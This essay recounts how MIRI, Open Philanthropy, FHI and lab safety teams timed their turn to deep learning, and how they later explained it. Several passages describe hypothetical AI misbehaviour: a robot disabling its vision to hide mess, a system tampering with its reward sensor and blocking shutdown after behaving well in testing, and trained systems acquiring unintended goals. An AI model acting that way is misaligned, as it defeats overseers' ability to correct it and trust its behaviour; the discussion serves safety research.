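# How AI safety organisations later explained the timing of their turn to deep learning

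## What was the turn to deep learning, and when did it happen?

AI safety research tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Two of the field's oldest organisations are the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, founded in 2000, and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University, founded in 2005. Deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems, drew wide attention only in 2012, and several safety groups put little of their effort into it for years afterwards. Some of these groups, or people who worked for them, have since published retrospectives on their earlier choices.

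A group's turn to deep learning is the point when it made neural networks the main subject of its research or funding. The safety teams inside AI companies did this around 2016 and 2017. MIRI had not done so by the end of 2018 and did not want to.

A neural network is a large mathematical function made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights (also called parameters), adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function to the next layer. Training usually starts from random weights. A program runs the network on examples and computes a "loss", a single number for how wrong the outputs are. It then works out how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and shifts every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. This procedure is called gradient descent, and deep learning uses it to train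 networks with many layers. Engineers choose the layout of the network, the data and the loss, but they do not write the rules that the finished network follows. MIRI's objection to deep learning starts from this fact and from the difficulty of reading those rules off millions or billions of weights.

### The milestones

Six events come up repeatedly in arguments about timing. In September 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, entered a network now known as AlexNet in a contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. It had 60 million weights, and they trained it on graphics processors to save time. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that, on the contest's 2010 images, the right label was missing from the network's five best guesses 18.9% of the time, considerably better than any earlier program. In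 March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's laboratory DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one.

The next event attracted far less public notice. In June 2017, *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, a network design that relies on "attention" to weigh each part of a text against the other parts. The paper presented the design as an advance in machine translation. The transformer beat the best earlier English-to-German systems by more than two points on a standard score, and it trained faster because more of the work could run in parallel.

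OpenAI, a laboratory that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others had founded in 2015, then made transformers much larger. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion weights and was trained only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. Without further training, it could answer questions, summarise and translate to a limited extent. OpenAI acknowledged that its scores on those tasks were far from the best available, but expected them to rise with more computing power and data. In May 2020, OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* introduced GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights. GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a handful of examples, which GPT-2 mostly could not do according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), though specialised systems still beat GPT-3 on some tests. OpenAI released ChatGPT, a later,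 conversational relative of GPT-3, on 30 November 2022.

### The organisations

MIRI's main programme in these years was agent foundations, mathematical research on idealised reasoning and decision-making that is not tied to any one way of building AI. MIRI published its first agenda for this work in 2014. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, Nate Soares (2018) wrote that the work aimed to clear up confusion about ideas such as "alignment", so that whoever eventually built powerful AI would understand the problem clearly. One result he cited was logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

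Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, began working on AI safety in 2015. Berger and Oehlsen recall in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that it mostly funded academic research, institutions that could study policy, and the training of specialists. In 2016, it estimated at least a 10% chance that AI as consequential as the Industrial Revolution would arrive by 2036.

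The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had a broader scope. Its founder, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, told Asterisk for its article *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that he had wanted a place to work full-time on "big-picture questions". He hired people from several disciplines who could work without an established method. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the risks of advanced AI to a wide readership. FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

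The Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016), or CHAI, opened at the University of California, Berkeley, in August 2016 under the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Open Philanthropy gave it $5,555,550 over five years. CHAI set out to study value alignment. In *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, Conn (2016) explained this as training machines to work out what a person really wants instead of relying on what a programmer first wrote down.

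OpenAI and DeepMind had their own safety teams. Dario Amodei was leading safety research at OpenAI by late 2017, when TWIML AI interviewed him for *AI Robustness and Safety with Dario Amodei* (2017). Jeff Kaufman reported in *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017) that Amodei thought the most valuable safety research also helped with present-day problems and could be pursued like any other machine-learning research. DeepMind's early recruits included Jan Leike and Victoria Krakovna, a statistician who had co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Business Insider reported that both joined to work on AI safety.

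### The first safety work on neural networks

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), the paper that usually marks the start of this work, appeared in June 2016, nearly four years after AlexNet. It listed five problems that researchers could begin to test on existing systems, and illustrated them with an imaginary cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody had told it not to (a side effect). It might switch off its own vision so that it saw no mess (reward hacking). Its owners might be unable to check its work often enough. It might experiment with a wet mop by putting it in an electrical socket. It might also carry habits from an office to a factory floor where they were dangerous. Amodei, Olah and their colleagues, who came from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, argued that accidents could be discussed productively without invoking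 superintelligence.

"First" needs a qualification, because machine-learning researchers already had a large literature on robustness and safe exploration, which Amodei and colleagues reviewed. The new development was a research programme written around the neural networks of the time by people worried about very advanced AI.

In November 2016 Paul Christiano, one of the paper's co-authors, made the strategic argument. He asked what would follow if someone built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, without discovering anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He called such a system "prosaic AGI", and prosaic alignment is the work of making advanced AI safe when its builders use roughly present methods. Christiano thought the chance of prosaic AGI was above 10%, and argued that this was enough to make it the largest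 focus of alignment research, since researchers could start at once and would have the least time to spare if AGI came soon. Some researchers, especially at MIRI, thought the task was probably infeasible. He replied that nobody had shown this rigorously, and that a proper demonstration would itself be important news.

The following June, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind, introduced a working method for training a network on goals that nobody could write down as a formula. People watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the one closer to the desired behaviour. A second network learned to predict these choices by scoring each clip. The first network then learned to earn higher scores, while new comparisons kept correcting the second. With 30 minutes to five hours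 of human time per task, the method worked on most of the Atari games and simulated robot movements the researchers tried. About an hour of feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. Earlier researchers had used human comparisons to train systems, but on much simpler tasks. OpenAI (2022) trained ChatGPT with a later version of this method, in which people ranked written answers instead of video clips.

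MIRI responded to the same developments by publishing a second agenda in 2016 (Taylor et al., 2016). It set out eight research areas for aligning advanced machine-learning systems, and MIRI continued its work on agent foundations alongside it.

| Year | Deep learning | Safety groups |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet (September) | MIRI and FHI already at work |
| 2014 | | MIRI's agent foundations agenda |
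| 2015 | | Open Philanthropy begins work on AI safety |
| 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol (March) | *Concrete Problems* (June); CHAI opens (August); Christiano on prosaic AGI (November); MIRI's machine-learning agenda |
| 2017 | Transformer (June) | Learning from human preferences (June) |
| 2018 | | MIRI announces a search for alternatives to gradient descent (November) |
| 2019 | GPT-2 (February) | OpenAI at first withholds the full model for fear of misuse |
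| 2020 | GPT-3 (May) | Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI, helps start DeepMind's first large language model |
| 2022 | ChatGPT (November) | |

Richard Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, describes the years around 2016 as a "partial paradigm shift" in *What just happened?*, his critical history of the field. The shift seems to us to have been partial in timing as well as in ideas. The papers of 2016 and 2017 dealt mainly with agents that act in an environment, such as game players and robots. Even groups that had already turned to deep learning took up large language models, which turned out to matter most, only later. Ngo also recalls that people were slower to believe deep learning would keep improving simply by getting bigger than to believe it worked.

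### Three kinds of lag

A group can come late to deep learning for quite different reasons, and a defence against one charge may be no defence against another.

A lag in prediction means that a group did not expect deep learning to advance as far or as fast as it did. DeepMind is a useful example because it clearly did not ignore neural networks. Ngo, a former employee, recalls that the few people there who thought seriously about AGI mostly believed it would need a body, even if only a simulated one, and that the laboratory paid relatively little attention to GPT-1 and GPT-2. By this account, they misjudged which networks would matter. Forecasts or memos from the time would be better evidence than one person's memory.

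An organisation can see the case for deep learning before its hiring and grants reflect it. After MIRI adopted its machine-learning agenda, the next two researchers it signed, Abram Demski and Mihály Bárász, were both going to work mainly on agent foundations. MIRI hoped that the hires after them would work on machine learning. Such a delay is ordinary in a small organisation and is weak evidence of what anyone there expected from deep learning. This kind of lag can be found in budgets, staff lists and grant records.

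A group that lags by deliberate choice hardly sees itself as lagging. Soares wrote in 2018 that many at MIRI were "somewhat alarmed by the speed of recent machine learning progress". In the same post he announced research directions, begun in 2017, that sought a foundation for AI other than gradient descent, because MIRI expected systems built on current principles to be too opaque to align. This may have been a bad bet, but MIRI had noticed deep learning. The choice also rested partly on a forecast, since the alternative would be useful only if MIRI found it before others built AGI the usual way. A single decision can therefore involve more than one kind of lag.

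Whether any of these lags was a mistake depends on when it is judged. Judging a choice ex ante means asking whether it was sensible given what its makers could have known at the time. The main obstacle is hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was more foreseeable than it was once one knows it. The table above makes this bias more likely because it lists only the events that proved important. Even people close to the technology could misjudge what came next. When ChatGPT launched, some OpenAI employees bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. It had a million users within five days (Willison 2023).

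Some people could have known, though. In February 2019, OpenAI published its expectation that larger language models would do better. Ngo also recalls that Amodei wrote a long document around 2018, never released, arguing that computing power alone would carry AI most of the way. So what a group could have known depended partly on whom it talked to, and the public record may understate it.

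## How does MIRI explain its decision to work outside deep learning?

MIRI published its research plans in most years between 2014 and 2020, so readers can compare the reasons it gave at the time with the ones its staff gave later. From 2016 on, the central reason hardly changed. MIRI doubted that anyone could make an advanced AI safe if they built it the way people build neural networks. Its estimate of the time available and its hopes for the alternatives did change.

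### Agent foundations and a second agenda

The 2014 programme did not depend on any view about deep learning. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* described problems that Soares and Fallenstein expected almost any sufficiently advanced AI to raise. They gave the most room to what they called highly reliable agent designs. This part covered how a reasoner should model a world that contains it, choose between actions, assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has no time to prove, and trust a more powerful successor whose thinking it cannot replay step by step. Shorter parts covered systems that tolerate their designers' errors and ways of specifying what people value.

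In May 2016, two months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, MIRI began planning research on what would follow if fairly simple methods inspired by neural networks led all the way to AGI. Recent progress suggested that such methods could be very powerful and general. Half of MIRI's team (Jessica Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch) planned to spend most of their time on this research for at least a year. MIRI (2016) still called its research in general agnostic about whether advanced AI would resemble present machine learning.

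The new agenda posed eight problems about hypothetical future systems, which MIRI meant to attack mostly with theory. One was how a classifier that has seen tanks only on cloudy days, and scenes without tanks only on sunny days, could notice that a tank in sunshine is an ambiguous case and ask its operators. Another was how a system that has learned from examples of burritos could avoid making absurdly small ones that still count as burritos. A third was how a system could aim to put a real strawberry in a room when it could get the same sensor readings by fooling its own camera. By August MIRI (2016) was planning to split its research time between the two agendas, which was the closest it ever came to a turn to deep learning.

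Soares explained MIRI's work outside deep learning in that autumn's fundraising appeal. He wrote that MIRI was relatively pessimistic about aligning advanced AI unless researchers developed paradigms "more theoretically principled than present-day machine learning techniques". He thought people could align only a small fraction of the possible designs. Most of MIRI's work was meant to give the field ideas that would help whoever built the first AGI start close to one of those designs. In the discussion below the appeal, a MIRI researcher described the machine-learning agenda as preparation for a pessimistic scenario, in which AGI arrives soon and its technology is no more principled than deep learning.

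In 2016 MIRI didn't claim to know what kind of AI people would build, but it already had a view about what kind would be safe. Soares thought smarter-than-human AI could be 15 years away or 150, and MIRI's strategy of influencing the field through basic theory makes much more sense if the answer is closer to 150.

### How the machine-learning agenda ended

The "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems" (AAMLS) agenda lasted about a year. Jessica Taylor (2017) explained why in a personal statement, *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda*. She wrote that progress had been slow. Some concrete ideas she had about ambiguous cases looked like a dead end in retrospect. On many of the other problems, she and her colleagues had reached a slightly better but still vague understanding.

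Taylor thought the main cause was that the problems were very hard. She had picked them because they seemed important and plausibly solvable, but she had no strong intuition that progress was possible. Researchers in agent foundations could usually recognise what a good solution would look like, whereas with the strawberry problem it was unclear whether there was a mathematical statement to prove. She also strongly preferred theory, which was not enough on its own to make progress on these problems. She admitted that although she was officially the lead, she "mostly did other things in that time period", such as work on logical induction. She thought this was a better use of her time but made the official story somewhat misleading.

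MIRI's official explanation was brief. Its *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) reported that research priorities had "shifted somewhat" as Taylor and LaVictoire left and four other full-time researchers joined. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) stated that MIRI still considered the agenda highly important but had reduced its focus on it because the work had proved "less obviously tractable" than its other research. In its 2017 fundraiser, MIRI placed most of the agenda's problems under "robust delegation", the study of how to hand a task safely to another agent.

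Taylor's account makes the official reason look rather unconvincing. MIRI judged the problems less tractable after a year in which the person in charge had mostly worked on something else, and had used methods she thought were poorly suited to the problems. More effort might also have failed, but that same summer Christiano and his colleagues' experiments with human feedback produced a working method for a related problem. MIRI's experience is therefore weak evidence about what research on neural networks could have achieved in 2016.

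### Dewey's objections to the older agenda

In July 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, published a long criticism of the "highly reliable agent design" part of agent foundations. He began with the best case he could make for it, which was that safe development should start from a satisfying account of how an advanced AI should reason and decide. On this argument, designers without such an account would make many mistakes, and even a minor one could be catastrophic because people might be unable to correct the AI once it was powerful enough. Dewey and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write a more detailed argument, but found none of the results as persuasive as this simple one.

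Dewey agreed that existing formal theories of reasoning were unsatisfying, and that nobody should trust an advanced AI without some description of what it was doing. He doubted that MIRI's mathematics would provide that description. He estimated a roughly 20% chance that mature work of this kind would significantly help the builders of the first advanced systems if researchers did little other alignment work, and about a 10% chance after allowing for that other work.

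His first reason was that he could find no case in which a complete set of axioms had helped anyone to explain, fix or prevent a problem in a real AI system. Even the obvious candidate, AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, did not seem to have helped. He also noted that few AI researchers had become strong advocates of the work, and that the rest included some who took the risks seriously and whose judgment he trusted. Finally, he preferred Christiano's idea of training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve, because such a system could reach a disastrous decision only through steps that people had endorsed.

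A large part of Dewey's modest confidence in agent foundations came from the possibility that advanced AI would not look much like the machine learning of 2017. The leading systems of 2026 do look like it, since they are neural networks trained by gradient descent. By Dewey's reasoning, MIRI's theory should now be less likely to apply to them than he estimated.

Soares replied that Dewey had summarised the case decently, but he revised the part about mistakes. He meant choices that look small early on but later make a system very hard to align. He compared them to an early-1970s decision about how the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, which still causes security holes. He thought a typical flaw would more probably leave a careful team unable to reach AGI at all, or with a system it could plainly see was misaligned but could not fix in a reasonable time, than end in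 catastrophe. Soares largely accepted that there was no precedent for using complete axiomatic descriptions in this way, and thought AIXI had had little influence because it mostly combined ideas the field already had. He hoped for something closer to probability theory, which researchers use to justify and understand their methods without deriving a whole system from it.

Kaj Sotala offered a more specific parallel. Programmers who write software in which many processes share data often use temporal logic to state exactly what must happen and in what order. The logic describes only part of the program, but it still prevents errors. This seems to us a better answer to Dewey than the appeal to probability theory, because it is a case where formal work made real systems more reliable. However, it depends on engineers being able to say what each part of their program does, which they mostly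 cannot do with a trained neural network.

Another commenter objected that Christiano's approach looked more promising only because fewer people had tried to find flaws in it. Christiano answered that his proposals were also more concrete, and so easier to criticise, and that MIRI's approach would face many of the same problems. Dewey did not want MIRI's work to stop, because few others would fund or do it, and he thought MIRI was about the right size to find out whether the work was worth expanding. Open Philanthropy increased its support for MIRI later that year, partly because a machine-learning researcher had reviewed logical induction very favourably.

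The participants in this exchange disagreed about whether a theory of ideal reasoning would apply to neural networks, but nobody accused MIRI of overlooking neural networks.

### A different foundation for AI

By then MIRI was already changing course. *2017 Updates and Strategy* (April 2017) reported that its research staff had become more inclined to expect AGI before 2035, though they disagreed among themselves. AlphaGo was one reason. MIRI was struck by how few obstacles existing techniques had met on the way to beating the best human players, though it did not regard the program as a large conceptual advance. It lowered its estimate of how many new ideas AGI would need and gave more weight to scenarios in which AGI shared features with the machine learning of the time.

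The same document announced exploratory research in new directions, which MIRI would keep private until at least late 2017. So MIRI wound down its machine-learning agenda in the same year that it came to think machine learning more likely to produce AGI. This makes sense if MIRI also believed that such systems would be unsafe, because an alternative is more valuable when the default path is both likely and dangerous, though it is also less likely to arrive in time.

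MIRI set out the full argument later in 2017, working backwards from a good outcome. Someone would first have to end the period in which any careless project could cause a catastrophe with AGI. The most plausible tool was a limited AGI that could carry out a small set of engineering tasks. To use it safely, its developers would have to know what problem each part of the system was solving, which they could know only if they had chosen an understandable approach from the start. MIRI expected that most other approaches would take years to align afterwards, and it doubted anyone would have that long. It chose to work on the earliest step, steering researchers toward approaches they could align.

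In MIRI's 2018 post on its new research directions, Soares gave a technical reason for working outside deep learning. Gradient descent is powerful largely because it works on so many tasks, and he wanted another general procedure whose products people could understand. He did not expect it to match existing methods for speed or efficiency. Benya Fallenstein had started a forerunner of this work around 2015, before the alarm over AlphaGo.

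Soares used evolution to explain the danger. Natural selection favoured whatever left more descendants, but it produced humans whose goals only roughly match that, which is why they like ice cream and use birth control. Gradient descent might likewise produce a highly capable system whose goals differed from the ones its trainers had rewarded. MIRI thought that making existing systems more robust would not remove this danger.

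Soares hedged about the route to AGI but was much more definite that nobody yet had the necessary understanding of optimisation and goals. He allowed in a footnote that the easiest path to an AGI that people could align might run through descendants of deep learning. He also wrote that if deep learning was already on the brink of AGI, most of the value of MIRI's work would come from applying it directly to deep-learning systems. These two passages complicate the idea that MIRI was betting on deep learning to stall.

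The post also announced that MIRI would keep most of its results private unless it specifically decided to release them. Soares feared that insights about alignment could speed up AI in general, and reported that researchers thought more freely in private. He accepted that outsiders, including donors, would find the work harder to evaluate. People outside MIRI still can't check much of what happened next.

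### "Largely failed"

In December 2020, MIRI (2020) reported limited progress on the directions it had started in 2017. A year earlier it had described "steady progress" along with disappointment at the concrete results, but its senior staff had since become more pessimistic about the whole approach. Soares, the executive director, wrote that the search for an alternative to gradient descent, the private research that had excited him most, had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus.

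Soares was unsure whether the cause was poor execution by MIRI, the inherent difficulty of the subject, or a flaw in the underlying theory. Each would reflect differently on the original decision. If the execution was poor, the idea may still have been sound. If the subject was too hard, the question is whether MIRI could have known this in 2017. A flaw in the theory would count most heavily against the judgment of the people who chose it. Many at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory, and some staff were trying to rescue the work. So little of the research is public that outsiders have no good way to tell which explanation is right.

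MIRI stopped the work partly because Soares felt it was moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might come and how hard he thought alignment was. He might have continued at the same pace if he had believed AGI was 50 years away. The work therefore counted as a failure partly because of when MIRI expected AGI, and its forecasts had been getting shorter since at least 2017.

MIRI's research leaders remained "quite pessimistic" about most alignment proposals they had seen from anyone. MIRI said that losing confidence in its own directions had not made it less pessimistic about the others, and that whatever it tried next was unlikely to resemble the work popular elsewhere. This is coherent, since every known approach may be bad, but it also means that the project's failure did not lead MIRI to reconsider the judgment about deep learning that had motivated it.

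MIRI was scaling back its 2017 research directions but continuing its work on agent foundations, so the retreat was narrower than some readers assumed. MIRI also did some work related to deep learning. Evan Hubinger, then a MIRI researcher, spent part of 2020 comparing 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI, which he described as the leading ones in prosaic alignment. MIRI listed this among its public research for the year. So MIRI's leaders were willing to fund careful study of the approaches they distrusted, even if they did not want to lead it.

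### Did MIRI bet against deep learning and lose?

After the 2020 update, an online commenter wrote that MIRI had bet heavily against deep learning and lost badly. Rob Bensinger, who worked on MIRI's communications, agreed that this was "straightforwardly true in two different ways".

He granted that Yudkowsky had not predicted before the deep learning revolution that neural networks would be a big deal. Yudkowsky had expected milestones such as mastering Go to be reached by methods that were neither neural networks nor the older kind of AI that follows hand-written rules. He also granted that MIRI had bet on finding approaches that were easier to align. He said MIRI thought the bet would probably fail but was worth making because so much was at stake.

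Bensinger then wrote that MIRI's most relevant mistake would be if its prediction that deep learning is too opaque to align proved wrong, but that MIRI was as pessimistic as ever about aligning it. He asked what path would lead to a very good future if the first AGI came from the methods of 2021.

Different evidence bears on each of these claims. Yudkowsky made a forecast about what neural networks could do, and AlphaGo showed that it was wrong about Go. MIRI itself announced that its search for an alternative had failed. The belief about alignment concerns whether people can make a capable network safe, and neither AlphaGo's skill at Go nor MIRI's failure to invent something better settles that. Bensinger is right that conceding the first two points does not oblige him to concede the last.

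But the claims are partly linked. Someone who expects less from neural networks will think they have longer to build an alternative, so that project will look better to them. An error in the forecast could therefore have made the project seem more promising than it was. MIRI had corrected much of the forecast by April 2017 and went ahead anyway, so the error cannot explain the whole decision, though it may explain more of what MIRI did before 2016.

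Bensinger's account of the odds also does not fit easily with how MIRI wrote about the project at the time. In a 2018 post recruiting engineers, Soares acknowledged that many such attempts are doomed, but he thought it "very possible" that with the right people MIRI could clear up enough confusion before anyone built AGI. He also wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon", and two years later he called the main project a failure. None of this contradicts Bensinger outright, because Soares gave no probability, and an organisation can expect to fail and still be excited by its work. But the 2018 post did not give the impression that MIRI expected the project to fail. Private estimates from 2017 or 2018 would settle the matter, but MIRI has not published any.

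Bensinger's remaining claim is also more limited than it sounds. He wrote that people could probably align deep networks robustly with enough time, but he doubted they could do so in the few years before someone used AGI to cause a disaster. The claim is hard to test in advance because the decisive evidence would come only once AGI existed.

In another exchange, Bensinger described Yudkowsky and Soares as discouraged about their past research. He said they thought MIRI's work was producing results, but too slowly to make a difference. He warned that neither man had reviewed his wording, so his remarks are good evidence of how MIRI's staff understood the decision but weaker evidence of what its leaders thought.

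### Garrabrant on agents in general

Scott Garrabrant, who led much of MIRI's agent foundations research from 2017, has divided the older work into three eras, named after the people who shaped them: Yudkowsky from 2001 to 2013, Benya Fallenstein from 2014 to 2016, and himself from 2017. The staff changed almost completely between eras, but he thought they had all been studying roughly the same thing, agency in general. An agent, in this sense, is anything that pursues goals by modelling the world and choosing what to do, so his description makes the question of deep learning almost irrelevant.

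Many of MIRI's papers studied imaginary agents that act by proving theorems. According to Garrabrant, MIRI used these agents because they were the ones it could prove things about, and it hardly cared what an agent was made of. He particularly wanted to correct readers who had concluded that MIRI expected real AI to work like that. He added that the published papers made the work look more closely tied to AI than it was. As he remembered it, *Embedded Agency*, his overview with Abram Demski, did not mention AI at all before editing.

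Garrabrant wrote this in late 2021 in reply to John Wentworth, an independent researcher with a similar programme, and not to defend MIRI's timing. Wentworth had argued that MIRI's slow progress was only weak evidence that the subject was hard, because MIRI had been aiming at something else. Garrabrant replied that the aims were close, so Wentworth should treat MIRI's lack of progress as a warning. His account is more credible because the continuity he claimed made his own organisation's record look worse.

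Wentworth accepted that some general idea of agency lay behind all three eras, but denied that working it out had been the main goal for most of that time. Much of Yudkowsky's early writing was about how people can think more clearly. Later papers concentrated on how an agent can reason about itself, which is only one part of the subject. Garrabrant partly agreed, saying that MIRI's focus had changed over the years and that it may have cared most about agents that reflect on themselves. Wei Dai has made a different objection, that MIRI itself once planned to build the AI and so could hardly have been indifferent to how AI works.

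Even if Garrabrant is right about the aim, his account explains only why a researcher in 2014 could work on decision theory without a view on neural networks. It does not cover the 2017 directions, which were explicitly a search for something other than gradient descent. Nor does it answer critics who have pointed out that people who study agents in the abstract are not studying the networks that others are building, and that MIRI hired mathematicians to do the abstract work. Dewey also objected in 2017 that engineers may learn very little about their own system from a theory that applies to every possible system.

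### From research to policy

By January 2024, MIRI had stopped looking for a central research programme. In its strategy update, it made policy and public communication its main work and argued for an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. It did not expect its own or anyone else's alignment research to succeed in time.

The update's short history dates MIRI's focus on agent foundations from 2013 and describes 2017 to 2020 as a period of "engineering-heavy" alignment research. It leaves out the 2016 machine-learning agenda and does not indicate that the engineering was meant to find a replacement for gradient descent. Some of this is ordinary compression, since the history covers only MIRI's main focus in each period and the 2016 agenda never took up as much of its time as planned. Still, someone who read only this summary would not learn that MIRI had once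 assigned half its team to machine learning and had then looked for an alternative.

One reader praised MIRI for the humility it must have taken for such a prominent alignment group to change course. The praise is partly fair, because giving up on its own technical work as the main route to safety was a large concession for an organisation founded to do something about AI directly. But MIRI gave up because it thought time was short and the problem very hard, and both beliefs were consistent with its old view of deep learning.

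Yudkowsky and Soares made that view the basis of a public campaign in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. They stress that engineers grow modern AI through training rather than designing it piece by piece, so nobody knows what goals it ends up with. Clara Collier, the editor of Asterisk, objected in a review that Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusions as in 2008, when he imagined a completely different technology. Collier credited him with admitting that his long scepticism about neural networks was a mistake, but thought the admission had not changed MIRI's argument.

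The criticism applies more strongly to Yudkowsky's 2008 writing than to MIRI's later documents. By 2018 Soares was basing his argument on gradient descent, opacity and the gap between what trainers reward and the goals a system acquires, and the book makes much the same case. Collier's deeper complaint is that MIRI gives too little weight to how present systems are made, especially that they learn from enormous amounts of human writing and may pick up human values in the process. A defender of the book replied that its supplementary material answers this at length. Yudkowsky has conceded that he was wrong about what neural networks could do, but MIRI still defends its judgment that they are too dangerous to build on.

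## How does Open Philanthropy describe its early judgment of deep learning?

MIRI's staff concede that they underrated what neural networks could do. Open Philanthropy has less to concede on this point, because its executive director wrote in 2016 that deep learning and a few further breakthroughs might be enough to transform the world. Its leaders later regretted how slowly they had increased spending on technical research. Its grants fit the 2016 view well in some years and poorly in others.

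### The 2016 forecast

Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy at the time, published the main statement of this view, *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, on 6 May 2016. Karnofsky (2016) defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. One of his more concrete tests was whether AI could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, without human help and at about the cost of employing people.

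He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He was fairly confident that a much longer investigation would not lower his estimate below 10%, and highly confident that it would not lower it below 1%.

Surveys and trends contributed little to this estimate. In the survey Karnofsky found most useful, conducted by Müller and Bostrom in 2014, leading researchers were asked by what year there would be a 10% chance that machines could do most human jobs. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034, but Karnofsky suspected that most respondents had answered off the top of their heads. He gave more weight to long conversations with three technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They were friends of his and early in their careers, and he acknowledged that they did not represent the field.

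With three other researchers, the advisers drew up a list of "core open problems", kinds of human reasoning that nobody had yet reproduced in a machine. Karnofsky reported that the list was not obviously long. Further improvements to deep learning might solve many of the problems, and none clearly required decades of trial and error. The group's combined opinions pointed to a chance of at least 10%.

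The breadth of deep learning's recent successes impressed Karnofsky. In the image-classification contest that AlexNet had won, the best team's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, below a trained person's 5.1%. Similar methods had improved speech recognition, beaten Lee Sedol at Go, and learned many Atari games without being specially adjusted for each one. Karnofsky thought there was a "live possibility" that deep learning, perhaps with one to three more advances of similar importance, would lead to transformative AI. He and his advisers had looked for clear limits to the method and found none.

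Karnofsky did make a judgment about deep learning a year before the transformer was published, but he was much less specific about which neural networks would matter. He wrote that unsupervised learning, or learning from unlabelled data, might prove very hard and slow the field dramatically. Less than three years later, OpenAI successfully trained GPT-2 on unlabelled text. This is hardly a failed forecast, because he had not predicted the slowdown with any confidence, but he also did not single out language models in the post.

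The 10% figure is also hard to judge. It was a minimum, its deadline is ten years away, and no single outcome can show that a probability was right. There is better evidence that he had thought about the number. He put the chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years at no more than 5%, and he said that a longer or more varied list of open problems would have lowered his estimate for AI.

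### What the forecast implied for funding

In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky considered whether anyone could do useful work yet. He had previously given significant weight to the argument that AI methods would change so much before transformative AI arrived that current technical research would be irrelevant to it. A funder who accepts this argument has little reason to pay for safety research on neural networks, however impressive they are.

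Karnofsky gave two reasons for moving away from it. The argument is weaker if transformative AI may be less than 20 years away, and he had come across technical problems that seemed worth working on whenever it might arrive. One was a form of reward hacking in which a system tampers with the sensor that reports its rewards and stops anyone from switching it off, perhaps only after behaving well in testing. He also listed making machine-learning systems easier to understand, Christiano's proposals for alignment, and theory about how powerful AI ought to behave.

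He did not expect to spend much at first. Open Philanthropy could make few grants quickly, and it had less staff time to spare than money. Its "bet" for 2016 was therefore mainly senior staff time, and he warned that it could be a long while before it recommended large sums. The following year Dewey (2017), in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, told an audience that senior staff were spending a lot of time on the subject.

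Karnofsky also preferred work that would be useful in many possible futures to work that depended on a precise prediction. Above all, he wanted more people with strong technical backgrounds to think about the risks. This matters for judging the grants, because a funder with that policy would not put all its money into neural network research, even if it thought neural networks were the most likely route to transformative AI.

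### Karnofsky's account of changing his mind

Karnofsky had known the argument for AI risk since 2007, when he co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, from which Open Philanthropy later grew. In 2012 he published a long critique of MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, a personal document from 2016, he explained how he moved from critic to funder.

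The main obstacle had been the lack of experts who agreed with MIRI. Karnofsky assumed that people with the right knowledge had good counterarguments but were not bothering to give them. His best guess at the missing argument was that people would build advanced AI as a "tool", which gives humans information to act on, rather than an "agent", which pursues goals itself. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he got to know more people who worked in AI. They told him that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in MIRI's topics or afraid of looking unserious, and did not necessarily have concrete objections.

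Bostrom's *Superintelligence* changed Karnofsky's mind further. He had expected AI researchers to ignore or attack the book, and its favourable reception greatly surprised him. A conference in Puerto Rico in early 2015 settled the matter for him. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) concluded that the experts he had been waiting for did not exist, because no established field covered the subject.

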